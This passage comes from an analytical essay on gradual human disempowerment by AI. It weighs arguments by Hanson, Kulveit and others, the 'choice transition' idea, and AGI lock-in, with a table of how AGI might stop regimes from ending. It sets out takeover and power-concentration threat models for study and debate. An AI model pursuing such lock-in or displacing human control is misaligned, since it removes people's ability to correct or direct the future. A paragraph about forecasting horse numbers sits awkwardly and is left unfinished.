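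He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Fear of advanced AI might therefore cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity".

Jedlička is surely right that the process would not be quiet, but his examples show why timing matters. The writers' strike won restrictions on AI because the studios still needed writers. The machine-breakers lost after the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them, but those soldiers could have refused to go. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both strikes and uprisings, so resistance has the best chance while employers and armies still depend on people. Conflict could also speed up automation, because a frightened government has more reason to want police and soldiers that always obey. Countries may respond differently,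 but a cautious country would gain little if its rivals became much stronger by being less cautious.

Another objection is that people would have their own AI advisers, and that honest, capable ones could warn them long before it was too late. Warnings would help, but people could not solve the problem by acting alone. For example, an honest adviser might correctly tell a company's owner that keeping its human staff would bankrupt it. AI would also have to help people reach agreements with one another.

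### Successors with other values

Hanson doubts that losing control would be new. He argues that every generation has lost control of the world to descendants with different values, and that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general. A devout peasant from medieval France might be appalled by modern Paris, but few Parisians think he should have had the power to prevent it. Hanson regards AI systems as another kind of descendant, since people build them and they absorb human culture. In a 2009 blog post, he compared living among much more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees need neighbours who obey the law and respect property, but they can manage without shared values.

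This is a good argument against demanding that the future keep our present values, but it is less convincing as a argument that replacement by AI would be the same kind of loss. However strange their opinions, children need the same air, water and food as their parents did, so they have their own reasons to keep the planet fit for people, which an AI system might not have. The old also lose power to their children as they age and die, whereas replacement by AI would take power from the children too.

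Hanson argues that property law would keep people safe, because AI systems would need it to deal with one another and robbing people would put everyone's property at risk. The European settlement of North America gives some reason to doubt this, since settlers respected one another's title to land but many of them still took land from the people who already lived there. Laws protect only those whom the powerful choose to include, and humans might no longer be among the powerful.

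Some of the disagreement is moral, so studying past generations cannot settle it. People who think AI systems could have lives as worthwhile as ours may accept them as heirs even if they differ greatly from us, while people who care mainly about those alive now and their children will not.

### A transition that someone could choose

Strange Cities' *The Choice Transition* describes a possible break in humanity's favour. Ten billion years ago, physics was enough to explain what happened in the universe. Ten million years ago, the best explanation of life on Earth was evolution, and ten thousand years ago it was increasingly culture. Physics gave rise to life, and evolution gave rise to creatures with culture, but neither process could foresee or influence what its successor would do.

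People can partly see what is coming. They plan buildings and vaccination campaigns well but are much worse at choosing the long-term direction of the world. Markets and arms races still produce results that hardly anyone would have chosen, and the essay gives factory farming as an example. The choice transition would come if some person or group with enough power understood new forces before those forces took over, cared about the distant future and could act together. From then on, new forces would arise only with the approval of that person or group. A well-informed democracy could qualify, so this need not mean a single ruler.

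AI could help by improving forecasts, or by negotiating on behalf of thousands of people at once. AI inspectors might check a rival's compliance with an agreement without revealing its other secrets. But AI could also concentrate power in a few hands, make the choices itself, or make competition so fierce that nobody could pursue anything except growth. The last possibility is close to gradual disempowerment. The essay doesn't require a choice transition to have a good result, so rule by an immortal dictator would count as one too. The transition would favour humanity only if people made the choices and chose well.

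The decline of the working horse shows how easily a forecast can be wrong even when it is based on correct figures. In the mid-1920s, officials at the US Department of Agriculture noticed that farmers were breeding far too few horses to replace those that died, and warned of a coming shortage of work animals.

A reader of the essay raises the harder problem that anyone who wanted to stay in charge would have to control every kind of competition for ever, including evolution, markets and the spread of ideas. They would even have to control competition among their own ideas, because learning means trying things and keeping what works.

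### Could it be the last transition?

A choice transition could make one set of values permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and keep an institution working towards them for millions of years or more. They call this lock-in. It would end the series of transitions in one important sense, because nothing the institution opposed could come to power.

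The simplest part of the argument is about storage. Suppose each copy of a document has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of developing an error in a particular sentence. With three separate copies, someone can compare them each year and correct whichever one differs. This fails only if at least two copies develop errors in the same year, which happens about once in 330,000 years. With five copies, it fails only if at least three develop errors in the same year, which happens about once in 100 million years.

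Accurate storage is not enough, since people have argued for centuries about what well-preserved scriptures mean. But an institution could also store the AI systems that understood its founders' intentions, and run them again whenever a dispute arose. It would still have to survive the things that have ended earlier regimes:

| What has ended regimes | Example | How AGI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
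| Foreign intervention | The Allies' defeat of Nazi Germany in 1945 | One institution, or an alliance, dominates the world |
| Ageing and death | Spain's move to democracy after Franco died in 1975 | Software does not age, and a copy can replace a damaged system |
| Technical or social change that favours new values | The spread of the Reformation through printing | The institution controls what anyone may build |
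| Internal rebellion | The Russian soldiers who joined the crowds in February 1917 | AI officials and soldiers stay loyal |

The conditions in the first and third rows are the most demanding. A world with several competing powers would not meet them, and an institution that banned every dangerous invention might fall behind a rival it had failed to notice. All of this also depends on building AI systems that keep the goals people give them, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

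Karnofsky relied on lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he concedes that his discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and says he was criticised for this on Hanson's blog. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more careful, but it is mainly about what would be possible, which is a low standard. An institution with a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse each year would probably be gone within 700 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep that risk to about 1 in 1.4 million.
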